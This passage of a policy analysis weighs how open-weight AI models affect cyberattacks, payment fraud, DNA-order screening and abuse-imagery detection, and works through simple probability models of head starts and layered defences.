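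Zhang cites early polling in which experts tended to think AI would favour offence over defence in the short term. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* likewise suggests that AI agents seem mainly to help attackers, though they may also benefit small organisations.

The record of attacks is more reassuring. Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026 involved operational use of AI, and in the documented cases people still chose the targets. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 said that AI had greatly increased the discovery of flaws but that the expected surge in exploitation "hasn't materialized". This is decent evidence that there had been no surge in AI attacks by September, although investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. It is weaker evidence about GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for only a month.

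In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) frames the question as who could get a similar model anyway. In his basic example, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, while defenders take about 1.43. If the chance of finding one stays constant, 39% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders will still lack a substitute after a year. A release then gives new ability to a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers.

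Ordinary criminals may have no substitute for an open model, so nearly all of them gain from its release. The overall effect depends on how much harm they would do and how well defenders would use the model. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to an almost unrestricted release, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. His rates are illustrative, so his analysis is more useful for showing developers what to estimate than for choosing a policy.

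It can also show how long a head start for selected defenders needs to be. If their average time to put protections in place is six months, and sophisticated attackers find a substitute at the rate in Commey's example, then the chance that a defender finishes before the attackers get a substitute or the weights become public is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is 2 per year (the defenders' rate), λ is 0.95 per year (the attackers' rate) and τ is the length of the head start in years. The chance is 52% with a six-month head start and 7% with two weeks.

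Open models that are much better at hacking than earlier ones probably help attackers more than defenders for the first few months, because criminals can use a new ability immediately while defenders still have to install patches. Over several years the models could help defenders more, especially if developers use them to remove flaws before releasing software.

### Slowing down the money

A fraudster with a perfect email still has to move the victim's money through a bank, a payment app or a cryptocurrency exchange. Delaying unusual payments gives the victim time to reconsider and the bank time to ask questions. Once a payment has been made, reporting the fraud quickly can also help. In 2024 the FBI tried to freeze about $848 million in reported transfers and held 66% of it. That is a good rate for victims who reported quickly, but the money held was only about 3% of the $16.6 billion in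 losses reported to the FBI that year.

A call-back check is useful against fake invoices and cloned voices. If an email announces that a supplier has changed its bank details, an employee rings the supplier on a number already on file. The quality of the fake hardly matters because the fraudster normally won't answer that call. An incoming call doesn't provide the same protection. Criminals broke into the email of a customer at one of the banks in Project Glasswing and made fake phone calls to support a $1.5 million transfer. The bank stopped the transfer with help from Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose this example to promote its model, but it shows how a bank can stop a fraud after the deception has worked.

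Banks have more reason to make these checks if they pay when the checks fail. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people tricked into making a domestic transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which is sensible because only the receiving bank can investigate the account collecting the money.

The rule hasn't obviously reduced fraud, though. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported that cases of this kind fell by 8% in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier, but losses rose by 12%. Banks do better when a criminal uses a stolen card or password. UK Finance estimated that they stopped 67% of such fraud by value in 2024. Deceived customers are harder to protect because they make the payment themselves and may insist that it is genuine. Criminals can also ask for cryptocurrency or payments abroad, which the British refund rule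 doesn't cover.

### Materials for weapons

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work against both experts and novices, whether or not they used an AI model.

Screening is only as good as the least careful supplier, because an attacker needs only one to fill the order. In a test published in 2024, researchers at MIT placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. Screening has been voluntary in most countries, so careful companies pay for checks that their competitors can skip.

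Software that screens DNA orders can improve quickly. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that the DNA for them got past existing screening software. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to work. DNA suppliers could install the update, even though nobody can withdraw the AI tools that made the redesigns possible.

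Screening DNA orders doesn't stop an attacker who gets a dangerous organism or toxin without ordering DNA. Controls on materials cover some of the other routes. In the EU, for example, members of the public need a licence to buy certain chemicals used in explosives, and sellers must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. It's hard to know how many attacks such rules prevent, because someone who can't get the materials may give up. Mandatory DNA screening still seems well worthwhile, since it places little burden on honest laboratories.

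### Images that already exist

Making or sharing abuse imagery causes harm. A child whose likeness an offender has used is a victim even if the image never leaves the offender's computer. Defences that depend on finding the image therefore act only after some harm has occurred.

The main tool is image matching. An organisation such as the IWF turns a known illegal image into a short code, or hash, that stays nearly the same if somebody resizes or compresses the picture. Platforms compare new uploads with a list of these codes and block the matches. This works well for copies but misses newly generated images, because they aren't on the list.

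If offenders share an image 100 times and an analyst adds it to the list after the tenth, matching could block the other 90, but it would block none of 100 different images shared once each. Image generators make it much easier to produce that many different images. Other software can flag new images, but it makes more mistakes, and a platform can't use it on files that stay on a private computer.

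Removal still helps victims, because each further copy can harm them again. But it can't replace measures that act earlier, such as taking down custom models built for abuse and prosecuting the people who make them.

### How partial defences add up

A defence that stops fewer than half of all attempts can be useful in combination with others. Thinking Machines describes preparing for open models as building layers of defence, starting with organisations that patch their systems or catch attacks in progress. If three independent layers stop 30%, 40% and 50% of the attempts that reach them, the share that gets through is

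0.70 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.21

or 21%. For ransomware, the layers might be patching, detection and backups that let the victim recover without paying.

The layers are rarely independent. A criminal with an employee's stolen login doesn't need an unpatched flaw and may look normal to the detection software. If a fifth of criminals know a trick that defeats all three layers, and the rest face them as before, 37% of attempts get through (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.21). If the two weaker layers stop only attempts that the strongest would have stopped anyway, 50% get through. Defenders should therefore look for layers that fail for different reasons. A bank's call-back is a good addition to an email filter because a better-written email doesn't help the criminal pass the call-back.

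The amount of crime also depends on the number of attempts. If cheap AI agents let criminals make five times as many attempts, 105 would get through the three independent layers for every 100 that criminals used to make. The defences would stop most attempts, but slightly more crimes would succeed than if criminals had made the original number of attempts with no defences.

The same layers are less useful against crimes where a single success would be a disaster. Stopping 79% of fraud would be an enormous improvement, but if there were five independent attempts at a biological attack, each with a 21% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 69%.
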